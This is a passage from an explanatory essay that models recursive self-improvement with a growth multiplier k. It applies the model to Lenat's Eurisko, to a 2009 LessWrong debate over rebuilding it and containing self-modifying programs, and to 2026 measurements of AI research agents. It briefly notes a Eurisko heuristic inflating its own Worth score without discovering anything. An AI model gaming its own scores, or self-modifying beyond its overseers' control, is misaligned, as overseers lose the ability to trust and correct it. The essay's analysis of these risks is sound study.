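|---|---|---|---|
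| 0.5 | 0.1 | Almost none | 200 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 259 | About 11,700 | No limit |

The optimising compiler has a k of 0.2, because each gain is a fifth of the previous one (20 percent, 4 percent, 0.8 percent).

When each neutron in a chain reaction leads to about one other, a small difference in that number can decide whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. Yudkowsky gave the example of a reactor in which the number is 0.9994. One neutron then produces a total of about 1,700 and the reaction dies out. At 1.0006 it keeps growing. The two cases look almost the same early on. Even values of 0.9 and 1.1 give sequences that start fairly close together, with 100, 90, 81 and 100, 110, 121.

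The model doesn't specify how long a round takes, so growth without limit need not be fast. At a k of 1.1, the number of new improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. That is about a week if a round takes a day, but about seven years if a round takes a year, which gives other people plenty of time to catch up or intervene. The model also counts a tiny improvement the same as a huge one.

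The value of k is also unlikely to stay constant. It could rise as a program becomes more capable, or fall as the program uses up the easy improvements. AM's hit rate, for example, fell as its definitions got longer. In a new field, k could therefore start above 1 and later fall below it.

### Why nobody can work out Eurisko's k

Eurisko's stall suggests that its k ended up below 1, but the published figures don't show how far below or whether it was ever above 1.

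The mathematics runs produced 11 useful heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot in about 500 hours. Calculating k from this requires knowing which of the 18 led to others. Eurisko recorded which heuristic had created each unit, so this information probably existed, but Lenat published only a few examples. He also didn't report when each of the 18 appeared, so the published results don't show whether the pace was rising or falling.

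The H13 experiment has better figures, but they still don't settle the value of k. If every useful heuristic that H13 led to counts, k could be 4, since Lenat kept four. But with those four in place, the second run found only two promising variants of H13, the same number as the first. If only additional promising variants count, k is 0.

Eurisko's own scores also cannot be used to determine what counts as an improvement. H59 reached a Worth of 999 without discovering anything, and Lenat rewarded heuristics that he understood and liked.

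Lenat's help is probably the biggest obstacle. Physicists can keep a reaction going in a reactor with a k below 1 by supplying neutrons from outside. Similarly, suppose Lenat added 5 useful heuristics a week and each useful heuristic led, on average, to half of another one the following week. The program would settle at 10 new heuristics a week for as long as he kept helping. An observer would see a steadily improving program, although k was only 0.5 and progress would die out within weeks if he stopped.

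Researchers could avoid some of these problems by running the recovered code without human help, keeping a complete record of which heuristic led to which, and testing each new heuristic by removing it and repeating part of the run. The k they measured would still apply only to that version of Eurisko and the field they chose.

### The argument over rebuilding Eurisko

In 2009 a LessWrong member proposed rebuilding the program in the open. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, the proposer found it laughable that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough after almost thirty years, and asked whether it might be a case of Clever Hans. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people.)

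Yudkowsky replied that he was glad Eurisko's source code was unpublished and that rebuilding the program would not help humanity. When someone asked whether he really thought AI was that easy, he said he didn't know much about the range of possible self-modifying programs, so he thought anything even slightly more impressive than what people had already tried had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong.

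Yudkowsky didn't think Eurisko itself had come far enough to be dangerous, but he thought that anyone who followed its approach far enough would end in disaster. He argued that a safe self-improving system would need to change itself precisely, according to a theory of how its own intelligence works, so that its goals survived the changes. Eurisko instead kept whatever seemed to work.

Other participants disagreed with him for different reasons:

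- One pointed to the state of the field. A paper from 2005 by leading researchers had tested its learning method on a simulated monkey in a playroom of 5 by 5 squares, which was hardly a threat to anyone. Another replied that the brains of apes and humans are very similar too, so a small change might make a large difference.
- Some thought secrecy would backfire. If careless people were going to build such programs anyway, careful people needed to know at least as much as they did.
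- Others hoped that playing with small self-modifying programs would help researchers find the precise theory that Yudkowsky wanted. One participant who used to believe this had given it up, because only loose intuitions seemed to carry over.
- One suggested limiting the program to mathematics and its own code, with proofs as its only output. A critic answered that people could adapt the same ideas to less restricted uses.
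- Another thought the fear itself was the danger, because it might discourage people from building software that civilisation would need to survive.

Much of this depends on how close Eurisko's k was to 1, where k is the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Nobody knew its value. Suppose a rebuilt version raised k by 10%. If k was originally 0.5, it would rise to 0.55, and 100 starting improvements would lead to a total of about 222 instead of 200. If k was originally 0.95, it would rise to 1.045, and the total would have no limit. Yudkowsky's caution makes sense if the second case was a real possibility. But Lenat's reports contained little evidence of it, and by Yudkowsky's own account the program had stalled even with Lenat's help.

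Faster computers would have made little difference. They shorten each round, but k stays the same if the program makes the same changes. They could raise k a little by letting the program search further in each round, as in the compiler example.

Another obstacle was that Lenat's papers describe Eurisko's loops, but turning the descriptions into a working program would have taken a lot of invention. One participant spent half an hour with the papers, couldn't work out what the main loop looked like, and told Yudkowsky that he could stop worrying for the moment. Ritchie and Hanna had run into similar trouble with AM.

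Since Eurisko's code was recovered, anyone has been able to run it, and nobody has reported anything alarming. The worry about this program now looks excessive. That doesn't settle whether people should publish self-improving programs in general, because Yudkowsky was mainly worried about what others might build next. But keeping Eurisko closed also prevented the experiments that could have shown how much there was to worry about.

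### Measurements from 2026

AI systems that do AI research are now much stronger evidence about recursive self-improvement than Eurisko is. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks models could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tests. That length had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported the same month that in October the company's agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. These systems do part of the work of building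 their successors, which Eurisko barely did, and the measurements can show whether the pace is changing because they use defined tasks and are repeated over time. They still don't give a value for k, because researchers and additional computing power also contribute to each new model, and neither set of figures shows how much sooner the next model arrives because of the AI systems' work. Progress was also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so the work that people still have to do could hold back the whole process, much as it did for Engelbart.
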